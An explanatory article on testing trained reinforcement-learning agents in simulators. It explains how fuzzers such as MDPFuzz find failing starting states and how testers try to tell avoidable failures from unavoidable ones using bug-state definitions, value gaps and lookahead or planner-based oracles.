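# Telling avoidable from unavoidable failures when testing a trained agent

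## Testing a trained agent from chosen starting states

Failure testing of trained agents means starting an agent in many different situations inside a simulator and recording those from which it fails, for example by crashing or falling over. The agents are programs that have learned by trial and error, through reinforcement learning, to make long sequences of decisions, such as those needed to steer a car or walk on two legs. Most of them choose their actions with a neural network, which cannot be read line by line like ordinary code, so testers run the agent and watch what it does.

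A failure found in this way may not be the agent's fault. A simulated car can start so close to a stationary lorry that no driver could stop in time, and a walking robot can start already toppling. Counting such cases as defects overstates how bad the agent is, but to exclude them, a tester has to know whether a better outcome was possible from each starting state. Finding this out takes a lot of work, and researchers disagree about how to do it and how much a tester needs to know.

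### The parts of a test

The usual mathematical model of such a task is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a set of initial states S₀ and a transition function T. A state records everything relevant about the situation at one moment. For a car, that means its position, speed and lane, and those of the vehicles around it. T(s, a) is the probability distribution over next states when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that this distribution depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Testers rely on this assumption whenever they start an agent in the middle of a task without supplying a history.

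During training, the agent also receives rewards, which are numbers that are higher for better outcomes, and it adjusts its behavior to collect more reward. Training produces a policy π, a rule that picks an action π(s) in each state s. Following π from a state s₀ produces a run, the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, and so on, where π picks each action and T gives each next state.

Testing makes some demands on the simulator that training does not. In 2022 Eniser, Gros and colleagues, in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, listed the four operations that their testing tool needs. The simulator must produce a random initial state, jump to any state the tester names, advance by one step when given an action, and accept a random seed. A random seed is a number that fixes all of the simulator's chance events, so that a tester can repeat a run exactly. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable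 Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly define a test case as a pair, a starting state together with the key that settles the randomness. (Software testers also use "seed" for an input from which a search begins. That is a different thing, and both senses turn up in this literature.)

The tester also has to define failure. A failure condition, written φ, is a property that a state either has or lacks, and a run fails if any state along it has the property. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, tested driving agents in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and counted only collisions as failures. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the same simulator but also counted any run in which the car had not reached its destination within 200 steps, so a slow and careful drive could count as a failure.

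Nobody can try every starting state. In the CARLA setup that Kang and colleagues used, a starting state is a list of 66 numbers describing the route, the weather, the tested car and the other vehicles. Just ten values for each number would give 10⁶⁶ combinations. The fuzzer is the part of a testing tool that picks which states to try. The term comes from software testing, where fuzzers feed programs large amounts of randomly altered input. The fuzzer of Pang and colleagues makes small random changes to a known starting state and runs the agent from the result. If the agent crashes, the tool records the new state as a finding. If the agent doesn't crash but collects less reward than before, or passes through a sequence of states unlike those already seen, the tool keeps the new state to change further. Eniser and colleagues instead run a few random actions in the simulator from a known state,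 at most 3 in their driving game and at most 25 in their other two games, and keep the resulting state if it is far enough from those already collected.

Either method can produce starting states from which failure is unavoidable. A few random actions may bring a car to within a metre of the one in front before the test begins, and a random change to a 66-number description may place two vehicles with no route between them.

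The last part is the test oracle, the procedure for deciding whether a test result shows a fault. The simplest is a failure-only oracle, which reports the starting state whenever a run fails.

### Two crashes on the same road

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry. Traffic fills the other lane, so the car can only brake, and its brakes slow it at 8 m/s². A car braking from speed v with deceleration a covers v²/(2a) before it stops, so this car needs 400/16 = 25 m. A collision counts as failure, and nothing is random.

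If the car starts 10 m from the lorry, every policy crashes, because even full braking from the first instant leaves the car moving at about 15 m/s when it hits. Suppose instead that the car starts 40 m away and the policy under test holds its speed until the gap is 20 m, then brakes fully. The car still crashes, at about 9 m/s, but this crash was avoidable. A policy that began full braking within the first 15 m, or three quarters of a second, would have stopped in time.

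A failure count includes both starting states. Only the one at 40 m shows a fault in the agent, but a tester who ranked the failures by severity would put the unavoidable crash first because it is more violent.

The policy's mistake is to keep holding speed as the gap falls to 25 m; at 40 m, holding speed is still harmless. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a car that accelerates towards a wall. The policy fails avoidably from every state the car passed through before that decision, back to a corner it turned 27 steps earlier. Finding a starting state that leads to an avoidable failure therefore doesn't identify the decision that caused it.

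Testers of real driving software use similar arithmetic. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which describes a system that generates collision scenarios with language models, classes a collision as avoidable if the car had enough room at any sampled moment in the last two seconds before impact. Enough room means either 5 m to the side or a clear distance ahead greater than v²/(2a) + 1.5 m, where v is the car's speed and a is its braking deceleration, set at 6.5 m/s². At 20 m/s, that distance is about 32.3 m. The rule sorts both crashes above correctly, but the second only just. The late-braking car is 32.4 m from the lorry two seconds before impact, and a slightly later sample would have classed its crash as unavoidable. *Teach-to-Crash* itself treats the rule as weak evidence, a sign that some generic driver had room or time. The rule also depends on stopping distances, so it can't be used to test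 a walking robot.

### Bug states and seed-bugs

A general definition has to cover tasks with no such formula, and tasks in which chance plays a part. Eniser and colleagues build theirs from two probabilities. P_φ(π, s) is the probability that policy π fails when it starts from state s. P*_φ(s) is the lowest such probability that any policy at all achieves from s. The state s is a bug state of π when

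P_φ(π, s) > P*_φ(s),

that is, when π fails from s more often than it has to. In the braking example both probabilities are 1 at a gap of 10 m, so that state is not a bug state. At 40 m the late-braking policy has a failure probability of 1 while the best possible is 0. An avoidable failure, in the plain sense, is one that starts where some other policy would succeed.

The definition is useful when the outcome depends partly on chance. Suppose hidden ice covers the road in one run out of five and halves the braking force, so that stopping on it takes 50 m. From 40 m, even a driver who brakes at once now crashes one time in five, so P*_φ(s) = 0.2. A policy that waits until 30 m before braking also crashes only on the ice, so its failure probability is 0.2 as well. The state is therefore not a bug state for that policy, even though a tester who runs it often enough will see it crash. A policy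 that waits until 20 m still crashes every time, so the state remains a bug state for it.

Estimating a failure probability takes many runs (Eniser and colleagues used 50 per state), so they define a second notion, the seed-bug, that needs far fewer. For a fixed random seed r, a run of π from s is a seed-bug if it fails and some other policy succeeds from s under r. The late-braking run from 40 m is a seed-bug if the seed gives a dry road, but not if it gives ice, because then every policy crashes.

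The two notions coincide when nothing is random, because both probabilities are then either 0 or 1, and the first exceeds the second only if π fails and another policy succeeds. They can differ in a random environment, since a decision that loses under one seed may still be the right one on average.

An oracle can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a state that the oracle reports as a bug state although it is not one, and a missed bug is a bug state that it fails to report. On the dry road, the failure-only oracle raises one false alarm, at 10 m, and misses no bugs. An oracle that never reported anything would raise no false alarms but would miss the bug state at 40 m. Real oracles fall between these two, and many are deliberately designed to be closer to the second, with few false alarms but more missed bugs. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, 2022) describes test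 oracles as criteria sufficient to confirm some bugs but not all of them. A report from such an oracle proves that a state is a bug state, but a state it doesn't report may still be one.

### Why testers do not simply compute the answer

The tester can estimate P_φ(π, s) by running the policy. P*_φ(s) is harder to compute because it is a minimum over all possible policies, including ones that nobody has trained. If s already satisfies the failure condition, P*_φ(s) is 1. Otherwise, each available action has an average of P*_φ over the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities, and P*_φ(s) is the smallest of these averages. Computing the value at one state therefore requires the values at its successors, then at their successors, and so on through every relevant state.

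Completing this calculation also solves the task, as far as avoiding failure goes, because choosing the action with the smallest average in each state yields a policy that fails as rarely as possible. Checking only one state does not avoid the problem. If a policy always fails from s, then s is a bug state exactly when some other policy has a chance of succeeding from s, and finding out whether one does is planning. Steinmetz and colleagues conclude that an exact check would be infeasible for the very tasks people want to test, since they train policies mainly for tasks in which planning is infeasible. In *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023) rate deciding whether a state is a bug as about as hard as optimal planning.

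Experiments support this, within limits. Eniser and colleagues could compute a perfect oracle for only one of the three games they studied, the simplified two-lane highway. Steinmetz and colleagues worked on planning puzzles in which a bug can also mean reaching the goal at a higher cost than necessary, and they found that a perfect check of cost was infeasible on most of them.

However, the comparison with planning applies to what the tester is checking, which may be easier than what the agent had to learn. For example, a driving policy learns to reach its destination without crashing, but a tester who asks only whether a crash was avoidable can ignore the destination. Jain and colleagues found that this narrower question often took little computation to answer in their benchmarks.

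The amount of computation needed depends on the task. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) describes a method that starts from the failing states and works backwards, marking a state as unsafe once every action available there might lead to a state already marked. In the road example above, it would start with the collisions and mark, step by step, each combination of speed and gap from which the car can no longer stop. Its running time is proportional to the number of states and transitions, but that number multiplies with every variable added to the state description. Schmalz and Jain judge the method unusable in practice because there are too many unsafe states to work through.

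### Four answers to the same problem

There is agreement that testing from a hopeless starting state cannot measure a policy's quality. Betten and colleagues state this outright, and Pang and colleagues define bugs only for starting states that an optimal policy would survive. The disagreement is over what to report when the tester cannot compute what an optimal policy would do.

Pang and colleagues aim to report every failure and rely on the fuzzer to keep states where failure is unavoidable out of the search. Steinmetz and colleagues instead report a failure only when the tester can show a better solution from the same state. Eniser and colleagues run the policy on a state and on a relaxed version of it, which is no harder to solve, and report a bug when the policy does worse on the relaxed version. Kang and colleagues count a crash as the agent's fault only if a second, independently trained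 agent completes the task from the same starting state.

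## The case for reporting every failure

A failure-only oracle needs a single run from each starting state and uses only the policy, the simulator and a failure condition, which the tester already has. It does not need a second agent, a model of how the environment works, or a way to make a state easier or harder.

Reporting every failing run also guarantees that the oracle catches every seed-bug among the states and seeds it tests, because a seed-bug is by definition a failing run. The oracle's only mistakes are false alarms. A filter could remove some of these, but an imperfect one may also remove real faults. A tester of aircraft software might reasonably prefer reading through some unavoidable failures to overlooking one collision that the software could have prevented.

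The guarantee holds only for the seeds tested. If a policy fails from some state one time in ten and a better policy never does, a single run misses that bug state nine times out of ten. Some simulators also make it hard to fix the seed. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found no way to control all the randomness in CARLA, where vehicles pick their next direction at random when they enter an intersection.

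The simple oracle is also faster. In 12 hours of testing a CARLA driving agent, Pang and colleagues tried 3,587 altered starting states, or about one every 12 seconds. An oracle that needed a second run from every state would cover roughly half as many.

Pang and colleagues also had a reason for judging runs by their outcomes. Earlier testers of neural networks had mostly looked for inconsistent outputs, such as a steering command that changes when the image barely does. To see how much odd decisions matter, Pang and colleagues took 1,000 ten-second drives and forced the steering fully left or right in randomly chosen frames. No drive ended in a collision when 1% of the frames were forced, and only 11.5% did when half were. An odd decision is therefore weak evidence of danger. But the experiment doesn't show that a collision is good evidence of a fault, because it didn't test whether another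 driver would have avoided it.

### How MDPFuzz searches

MDPFuzz, the tool that Pang and colleagues built, changes only the starting state and then leaves the run alone. In CARLA it changes the positions and angles of all 100 vehicles. In ACAS Xu, a system that steers aircraft away from one another, it changes the positions and speeds of two planes. The other two tasks are Coop Navi, in which three agents must reach landmarks without colliding, and BipedalWalker, in which a two-legged robot crosses rough ground. There the tool changes the agents' positions and the order of the terrain. A search goes as follows:

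1. The tool samples random starting states, for two hours in the standard setup, and runs the policy from each. It also shifts each state slightly and measures how much the total reward changes relative to the size of the shift. This is the state's sensitivity.
2. It picks a stored state, favoring those with high sensitivity, and makes a small random change to it.
3. It runs the policy from the new state for a fixed number of steps, between 100 and 300 depending on the task.
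4. If the run meets the failure condition, the tool adds the starting state to its list of crashes.
5. If not, it stores the new state for further changes, provided that the run earned less reward than the run from the state it came from, or that the sequence of states was new. It then returns to step 2 until 12 hours have passed.

To decide whether a sequence is new, the tool estimates how probable it is given the sequences seen so far. Under the Markov assumption, the probability density of a whole sequence factors into

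p(s₀) × ∏ p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ),

so the tool has to learn only two densities, one for single states and one for pairs of consecutive states. It models each as a mixture of ten bell curves and treats a sequence as new if its density is below 0.01. Comparing a new sequence with 1,000 stored ones directly took 54 seconds; this estimate took a quarter of a second.

The searches produced 598 crashes: 253 from two CARLA agents, 136 from ACAS Xu, 129 from BipedalWalker and 80 from Coop Navi. No step tests whether another policy would have crashed too. The reward rule in step 5 may make states where a crash is unavoidable more common, because the tool keeps a new state with a lower reward whether the policy chose badly or the state is harder for every policy.

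Mazouni and colleagues found errors in the published code when they tried to repeat these experiments. The most serious was in Coop Navi, where the tool stored each run's final state instead of its initial state, so later tests could begin where an earlier run had finished, possibly in a collision. They reproduced the novelty rule's original advantage in Coop Navi with this error left in, but the advantage disappeared when they fully corrected the code. They concluded that the error was already there when Pang and colleagues ran their evaluation, so some of the 80 crashes may have come from starting states that no tester would have chosen.

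They then rewrote the tool from the published description and compared it with a simpler version that keeps a state only if it leads to lower reward. On seven tasks, with 5,000 tests each, the simpler version always found at least as many failures, with 175% more on ACAS Xu and 33% more in CARLA. Estimating novelty also more than doubled the running time on every task except CARLA, and none of the 20 further parameter settings they tried made it worthwhile. Both versions still beat random testing on six of the seven tasks. That is good evidence that a fuzzer guided by reward finds failures efficiently, but the replication also counted every failure, so it can't show how many were faults.

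### Newer tools and what they count

Later work has mostly tried to find more failures, or more varied ones, for the same effort. CureFuzz, which He, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, replaces the density estimate with two small neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to predict the first network's output on the states the search has visited. A large prediction error marks a state as unfamiliar, and the tool favors starting states that lead to such errors. In 12-hour searches, CureFuzz found an average of 295 crashes in one CARLA agent, compared with 120 for MDPFuzz. In BipedalWalker, the averages were 658 for CureFuzz and 126 for MDPFuzz.

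Reward is of little help in finding failures when an agent is already good. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, every successful run earns the same reward. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) therefore rely on the tester's idea of what makes a task hard. Their tool tries the hardest starting states first, such as a cart already near the edge and moving fast, and spreads the remaining tests evenly. On a Cart Pole agent that failed in about 0.2% of random tests, the tool needed 63 tests on average to find a first failure, compared with 492 for random testing and 2,341 for MDPFuzz.

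*DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs most of its tests in an imitation of the simulator, a model trained on the agent's training log to predict how a run will unfold. It uses the model to choose promising starting states and sends only 50 of them to the real simulator. With its best search method, an average of 14.5 of the 50 were new failures in a parking task, 21.5 with a simulated humanoid and 12.2 in DonkeyCar, a driving task. MDPFuzz found fewer than one new failure each in parking and DonkeyCar.

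| Work | What counts as a failure | Check that failures are avoidable |
|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | A collision, or a fall in BipedalWalker | None for individual crashes; BipedalWalker terrain designed to be passable |
| He and colleagues | The same; low reward alone does not count | None for individual crashes; same passable terrain; illegal starts and starts already in collision discarded |
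| Lin and colleagues | Losing balance in Cart Pole, a crash or missed pad in Lunar Lander, failing to reach the flag within 200 steps in Mountain Car, a fall by the humanoid | Yes, for the range of starting states as a whole |
| Xu and colleagues | A collision or failure to park, a fall by the humanoid, leaving the road in DonkeyCar | None |

Lin and colleagues are the exception in this table. They most needed to be, because their tool tries the hardest states first and so would reach any unsolvable ones first. They call a test valid only if some sequence of actions passes it. They checked that the states they considered hardest could be solved, and concluded that every failure was the agent's fault. This assumes they had identified the hardest states correctly. In Mountain Car, where a weak engine has to build up momentum to climb a hill, they expected most trouble at position −0.5, but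 the agent's failures clustered around −0.3. That is a reason not to rely on intuition alone, though it doesn't show that those failures were unavoidable. They also published agents for three of their four tasks so that others can check that the failures can be solved, which is stronger evidence.

Xu and colleagues made no such check, but their data allow a partial one. They reran thousands of starting states from the training log with the finished agent, and it failed from some states where an earlier version had succeeded. There were 20 of these failures in parking, 406 with the humanoid and 291 in DonkeyCar. Based on the failure rates they report, these were roughly 30%, 58% and 44% of the finished agent's failures in the reruns. They were not inevitable, because the earlier version had succeeded from the same starting states. Some of the reversals may be luck, since they reran each state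 only once. The remaining failures could be avoidable or unavoidable.

### Starting states known to be solvable

If the tester can guarantee that each starting state is solvable under the seed used, every failing run is a seed-bug. An oracle that reports every failure then raises no false alarms and misses no seed-bugs among its tests, so a more elaborate oracle could not be more accurate.

One way to get this guarantee is to design the range of starting states carefully. In BipedalWalker, Pang and colleagues kept the first 20 frames flat so that the robot could not fail at once, and put flat ground between any two hurdles so that a robot acting optimally could get past them. Their CARLA tests had weaker protection, because the simulator rejects abnormal starting states but a legal arrangement of vehicles can still make failure unavoidable for a car.

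The other way is to solve the task first and test the agent along the solution. Tappler and colleagues (2022) did this for Super Mario Bros. in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*. Their program explores the game by depth-first search. It keeps choosing actions until it reaches the goal or loses. After a loss it goes back one step and tries a different action, and if every action from there fails, it goes back another step. If Mario jumps too late to clear a pit, the search backs up until it finds a point where a jump clears it, then continues from there.

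When the search reaches the goal, the moves it didn't have to undo form a reference trace, a complete solution of the level. Tappler and colleagues call a state on this trace a boundary state if the search had to back out of one of its neighbors. The goal is still reachable from a boundary state, but a wrong action can lead to a position that is already lost. To test an agent, they replay the trace up to a boundary state, hand over control, and see whether the agent loses within 40 steps. They also test states slightly before and after the boundary, but only states on the trace, because an agent placed in a lost position will fail whatever it does and the tester learns nothing from it.

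With the simplest set of tests, one agent failed about 10% of the time and another about 38%. The trace uses only running and jumping to the right, which both agents could do, so either could have followed it. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training the agents took days on a cluster.

The guarantee covers only states on the trace, and one of their test sets includes states off it. To build that set, they go back a few steps from each boundary state and try every combination of actions before handing control to the agent, which can put the agent in a lost position. Chance also weakens the guarantee. They define a state as lost only if every policy is certain to fail from it, so a state from which even the best policy fails nine times in ten still qualifies for testing. A success found by the search shows that the agent could have succeeded, but not that it could succeed on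 every run.

The method also requires a task that a search can solve. Depth-first search can finish a level of Super Mario Bros., but it may never solve a task with many continuous controls. In that case the tester can start from a recorded human solution. Tappler and colleagues suggest using such recordings as a source of traces for another part of their method.

### What an unrestricted count measures

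Without a guarantee of this kind, the number of failures is a sum,

F = A + U,

where A is the number of avoidable failures and U the number that no policy could have avoided under the same seeds. A depends on the agent. U depends only on the environment and on which starting states and seeds the tester happened to choose. A high F can therefore mean a bad agent or a hard set of tests.

The total failure count is still useful for comparing agents on identical tests. Suppose no agent can succeed from 30 of 100 starting states, and an agent fails from 50 before retraining and 40 afterwards. Both totals include the same 30 unavoidable failures, so the drop of 10 is entirely in avoidable failures. But the total understates the proportional improvement, because it falls by a fifth while avoidable failures fall by half, from 20 to 10.

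Even the difference between two agents becomes unreliable when a fuzzer generates the tests. MDPFuzz chooses its next starting state according to how the agent did on earlier ones, so two agents soon face different tests and U no longer cancels. Comparisons between fuzzers have the same problem. If the BipedalWalker terrain is as passable as its designers intended, CureFuzz's lead of 658 crashes to 126 there reflects real faults in the agent. But its lead of 295 to 120 in CARLA could come partly from traffic in which no driver could have avoided a crash.

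## The case for demanding a better solution from the same state

Steinmetz and colleagues require the tester to support each reported failure by showing a better way of acting from the same starting state. A developer who receives such a report can't dismiss the failure as unavoidable from that state. However, a fault goes unreported whenever the tester finds no better solution.

### The value gap

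The definition behind this rule covers more than crashes. The tester first picks a testing objective, which is a way of scoring runs. V^π(s) is the score that policy π achieves from state s, and V*(s) is the best score that any policy achieves from there. The state s is a bug in π if

|V^π(s) − V*(s)| > 0.

This difference is the value gap. Three common objectives fit the definition:

| Objective | V^π(s) | s is a bug when |
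|---|---|---|
| Avoiding failure | 1 if the run never meets the failure condition, otherwise 0 | π fails and another policy would not |
| Reaching a goal | 1 if the run reaches the goal, otherwise 0 | π never arrives although some policy would |
| Minimizing cost | Total cost of the actions taken, or ∞ if the run misses the goal | π misses a reachable goal or takes a needlessly expensive route |

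The first row is the avoidable failure from the braking example. If outcomes are partly random, V^π(s) becomes the probability of avoiding failure, and the value gap equals P_φ(π, s) − P*_φ(s), the difference Eniser and colleagues base their definition on.

The testing objective can be narrower than what the policy learned to do. Developers expect a driving policy to avoid every avoidable crash, but not to find the fastest route every time, so a tester can score crashes alone.

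Steinmetz and colleagues also considered defining bugs as single bad decisions, meaning actions that no optimal policy would take, but found that this would miss some faulty policies. For example, an agent might be in one of two connected rooms, each with its own exit, and follow a policy that always goes to the other room. If the agent only has to get out eventually, neither move is a mistake on its own, because the agent could still leave from the other room. Together, though, the moves keep it walking back and forth forever. A search for bad decisions would find none, while the value gap marks both rooms as bug states.

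### What proves a gap

Suppose that the tester can't compute V*(s) but has found some solution from s, with cost H(s). The optimum costs no more than any solution, so V*(s) ≤ H(s). If this solution is also cheaper than the policy's, H(s) lies between the two numbers whose difference matters, and

V^π(s) − V*(s) ≥ V^π(s) − H(s) > 0.

Suppose the policy delivers a parcel at a cost of 14, the tester finds a way to do it for 11, and the lowest possible cost is 9. The tester has proved that the policy's cost is at least 3 above the minimum, though the real gap is 5. The tester doesn't need to know the minimum to prove this, and may never learn it. If the tester's solution had cost 16, it would have proved nothing, because as far as the tester knew, 14 could be the minimum or far above it.

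Planning researchers have many methods for calculating the opposite kind of bound, an optimistic estimate h(s) that is never higher than the true optimum. The straight-line distance to an address is one example, since no road can be shorter. Suppose that such an estimate for the parcel is 7. The true optimum could then be anywhere between 7 and the policy's 14, and if it is 14, the policy has done nothing wrong. Subtracting 7 from 14 gives the largest possible gap between the policy's result and the optimum, but the tester needs to know the smallest.

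An optimistic estimate can show that a policy is not at fault, though. If h(s) were 14, no better delivery could exist, so s would not be a bug. Similarly, if the goal is unreachable even under generous assumptions, failure from that state is unavoidable. Steinmetz and colleagues check for this in their fuzzer, which skips random moves into states where the goal is easily shown to be unreachable. This removes some potential false alarms before testing starts, but it can't confirm a bug.

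### Why comparing two states through bounds adds nothing

A tester might hope to do better by comparing s with a nearby state s₀. Suppose the policy's solution has cost 6 from s₀ but 14 from s, a few random moves away. If the tester could show that the optimal cost rises by less than 8 over those moves, that would prove the policy's solution from s is suboptimal. This argument seems to need only rough bounds on the optimal cost at each state.

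Steinmetz and colleagues examined the ways of using such limits and proved that none helps. Whenever such a comparison confirms that s is a bug, the tester already has a solution from s that beats the policy's, so the simple test H(s) < V^π(s) would have confirmed it too.

The proof is short. Assume that the tester has no better solution at s, so H(s) is at least 14. The optimistic estimate h(s₀) is at most 6, because the policy itself solves s₀ for 6. As far as the tester can tell, the optimal cost could have risen from h(s₀) to H(s), which is a rise of at least 14 − 6 = 8. The policy's cost also rose by 8, so the tester can't rule out that the task simply became that much harder. In general, H(s) ≥ V^π(s) and h(s₀) ≤ V^π(s₀) together give

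H(s) − h(s₀) ≥ V^π(s) − V^π(s₀),

and the comparison fails.

The tester could also try to show that the task became easier from s₀ to s while the policy's cost fell by less. The bounds guarantee that the optimal cost fell by at least h(s₀) − H(s), if that number is positive. But without a better solution at s, the same bounds imply that the policy's cost also fell by at least that much, so the tester again has nothing to report. The only remaining possibility is that the two costs change by equal amounts in opposite directions, and to show this the tester would need to know the exact change in the optimal cost.

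The theorem covers limits that the tester works out for each state separately, but knowing how two states are related adds information. *Action Policy Testing with Heuristic-Based Bias Functions* (Schuler, Eisenhut and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. If one state can be solved at a cost of at most 5, and the optimal cost of a second state is known to be at least 2 lower, then the second can be solved at a cost of at most 3. A policy whose cost from the second state is more than 3 has a bug there. The relation gives the tester a new value of H to compare with the policy's cost in the usual way.

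### Where the better solution comes from

To apply the theory, the tester has to improve on what the policy did. Steinmetz and colleagues tried four ways of doing this.

One method uses Aras, a program that Nakhost and Müller (2010) introduced in *Action Elimination and Plan Neighborhood Graph Search* to shorten the output of planners that work fast but produce needlessly long plans. Aras takes a finished plan and repeatedly removes sets of actions that the plan doesn't need. It also builds a graph of the states around the plan and searches it for a shorter path. If Aras shortens the policy's own run from a state s, then s is a bug. Aras needs a finished plan to improve, so this works only when the policy reaches the goal. On its own, Aras can therefore detect wasteful runs but not avoidable failures.

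The lookahead oracle tries every sequence of up to two actions from s, then runs the policy from each resulting state. If the policy fails from s but succeeds after one of these openings, the opening and the rest of the run together form a solution, so the failure was avoidable. For costs, the oracle compares the total cost of the opening and the rest of the run with the cost of the original run. The search stops at two actions because the policies in these experiments took at least 0.2 seconds per decision and often made hundreds of decisions per run.

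Whether the oracle detects a bug can depend on how long each action lasts, as the late-braking car shows. The car starts 40 m from the lorry at 20 m/s and doesn't brake until the gap is 20 m. If each action lasts half a second, two forced steps of braking slow the car to 12 m/s. It then needs only 9 m to stop, so the policy's late braking is good enough and the oracle confirms the bug. If each action lasts a tenth of a second, two steps slow the car only to 18.4 m/s. It still needs 21 m to stop, so the policy crashes again and the oracle misses the bug.

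The other two oracles apply only where the agent can undo its actions. If it can always get back to a state at least as good as the one it left, no action can make a solvable task unsolvable. Every state the fuzzer reaches is then solvable, so every failure to reach the goal is a bug, and no search is needed to confirm it. Daum, Torralba and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning*, found that automatic planners can often check whether a task has this property. Driving doesn't have it, since a car can't undo a crash.

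If each action also has an exact inverse, the tester already has an upper limit on the lowest possible cost from s. Suppose the fuzzer reached s from s₀ by moves that cost 3 to reverse, and the policy's solution from s₀ costs 10. Reversing those moves and then following the policy from s₀ costs 13, so if the policy's solution from s costs 14, its gap is at least 1.

### How many bugs these oracles catch

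Steinmetz and colleagues tested ASNets, neural networks that learn to solve a family of planning puzzles from small examples. The puzzles involved no randomness and came from ten families, most of them used in the International Planning Competition, such as restacking blocks (Blocksworld), delivering packages by truck (Transport) and visiting every cell of a grid (VisitAll). To avoid wasting effort on hopeless policies, they used only puzzles that the policy solved from the official starting position. For each puzzle, the fuzzer had five hours to collect up to 200 test states by random walks of at most five moves, favoring moves to states from which the policy's route was long. Each oracle then had ten hours to work through these states.

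In six of the families, the agent can undo its actions and the policy failed from some test states. A perfect oracle would therefore confirm 100% of those failures as bugs, which gives a benchmark for lookahead. The table also gives the share of successful runs that lookahead and Aras proved to be suboptimal.

| Puzzle family | Failures confirmed by lookahead | Successful runs proved too expensive by lookahead | Successful runs proved too expensive by Aras |
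|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 65.3% | 49.0% | 20.1% |
| Satellite | 88.2% | 70.5% | 37.4% |
| Scanalyzer | 40.7% | 12.3% | 7.9% |
| Storage | 88.5% | 13.9% | 23.4% |
| Transport | 97.8% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| VisitAll | 19.8% | 12.2% | 15.4% |

The spread in the failure column may reflect how easily the policy escapes from loops in each puzzle family. These puzzles have finitely many states and no dead ends, so a policy that always picks the same action in the same state can fail only by looping. Lookahead tests whether two forced moves are enough to break the loop. They nearly always were in Transport, but in VisitAll the policy usually got stuck again, although the ten-hour limit may also have contributed. A tester relying on lookahead alone would therefore have missed about 2% of the avoidable failures in Transport and 80% in VisitAll, and could not have told from the oracle's results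 whether it was missing few or most of them.

The miss rate for costs is unknown in most families because there are no optimal costs to compare against. Restarting from s₀ rarely helped, and exposed no more than 5% of the successful runs in any family. Some failures are unavoidable in puzzles with dead ends, so Steinmetz and colleagues had to write a solvability test by hand for each of those families to serve as the perfect oracle.

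A robot experiment suggests that the lookahead idea also applies to other kinds of task. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) returned a robot policy to 48 recorded states, tried up to 16 alternative openings from each, and let the same policy continue from there. Picking the best opening led to success from 79.2% of the states, compared with 68.9% for openings picked at random. The experiment was designed to help the robot choose better, but the data also show that a single early choice can decide whether a task succeeds.

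### Does the search defeat the purpose of testing?

Eniser and colleagues object that telling bad decisions from bad luck in this way requires knowledge of optimal solutions, which "defeats the scalability of testing".

The objection is right about optimal solutions, but a tester needs only a solution better than the policy's. Eisenhut and colleagues compared an optimal planner with a combination of two less demanding methods. The combination used Aras where the policy reached the goal and a fast planner that accepts the first plan it finds where the policy failed. Both approaches had up to 30 minutes per state. The combination confirmed at least as many bugs as the optimal planner in five of the six puzzle families with reported results for both. In Transport, for instance, it confirmed bugs in 35.3% of the test states, compared with 34.4% for the optimal planner. In Storage both confirmed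 32.6%, and pooling the results of every oracle in the study added nothing. An optimal planner has to rule out every better plan before it can stop, which is unnecessary when any improvement would do.

Testers also have more time than the policy does. A steering system must respond within a fraction of a second, so it cannot use a planner that takes half an hour, but a tester can run one overnight. Steinmetz and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes hours to produce meaningful results and consider this reasonable for someone who wants to certify a policy.

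Training produces a long series of intermediate policies, and an earlier one may handle some states better than the final one. In *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (2026), Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann kept 20 such policies and ran up to five of them at a time. They also started some of them partway along the final policy's run. If an earlier policy finds a better solution from a later state on that run, the starting state is a bug too, because the agent could have followed the final policy to that point and then switched. Among the Blocksworld states that the final policy failed to solve, this method confirmed 35.4% as bugs, compared with 27.3% for a low-compute combination of Aras and a planner. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the earlier policies confirmed only 6.1%, compared with 60.1% for the planner combination. Using both methods together with comparisons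 between related states raised the figures to 75.0% in Blocksworld and 73.2% in Sokoban.

All these experiments used puzzles with a compact logical description, which planners like Aras were built for. Physics simulators usually have no such description. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a planner that needs only the simulator. It tries random sequences of actions, continues from where they lead, and backs up when it hits a failure. In Coop Navi, one of the tasks used to test MDPFuzz, the planner solved all but about 50 of 10,000 test settings. The trained agents failed in about 98 of the settings it solved, and the planner's solution provides a safe alternative for each of those failures.

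This approach is weakest when the search finds no solution. Mehta and colleagues then blame the environment. That is justified in a small grid world, where an exhaustive search can visit every state, but in a continuous task a setting that remains unsolved after an hour and a half may just be difficult. In Flappy Bird, where a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes, they count only about 2,300 of the 10,000 settings as either solvable or unsolvable. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, go further and draw a conclusion about the agent. They train a challenger on records of the tested agent's behavior and treat the challenger's failure to win as evidence that the agent is close to optimal. But by the argument from bounds, a solution that is no better than the policy's is not evidence of how far the policy is from the optimum.

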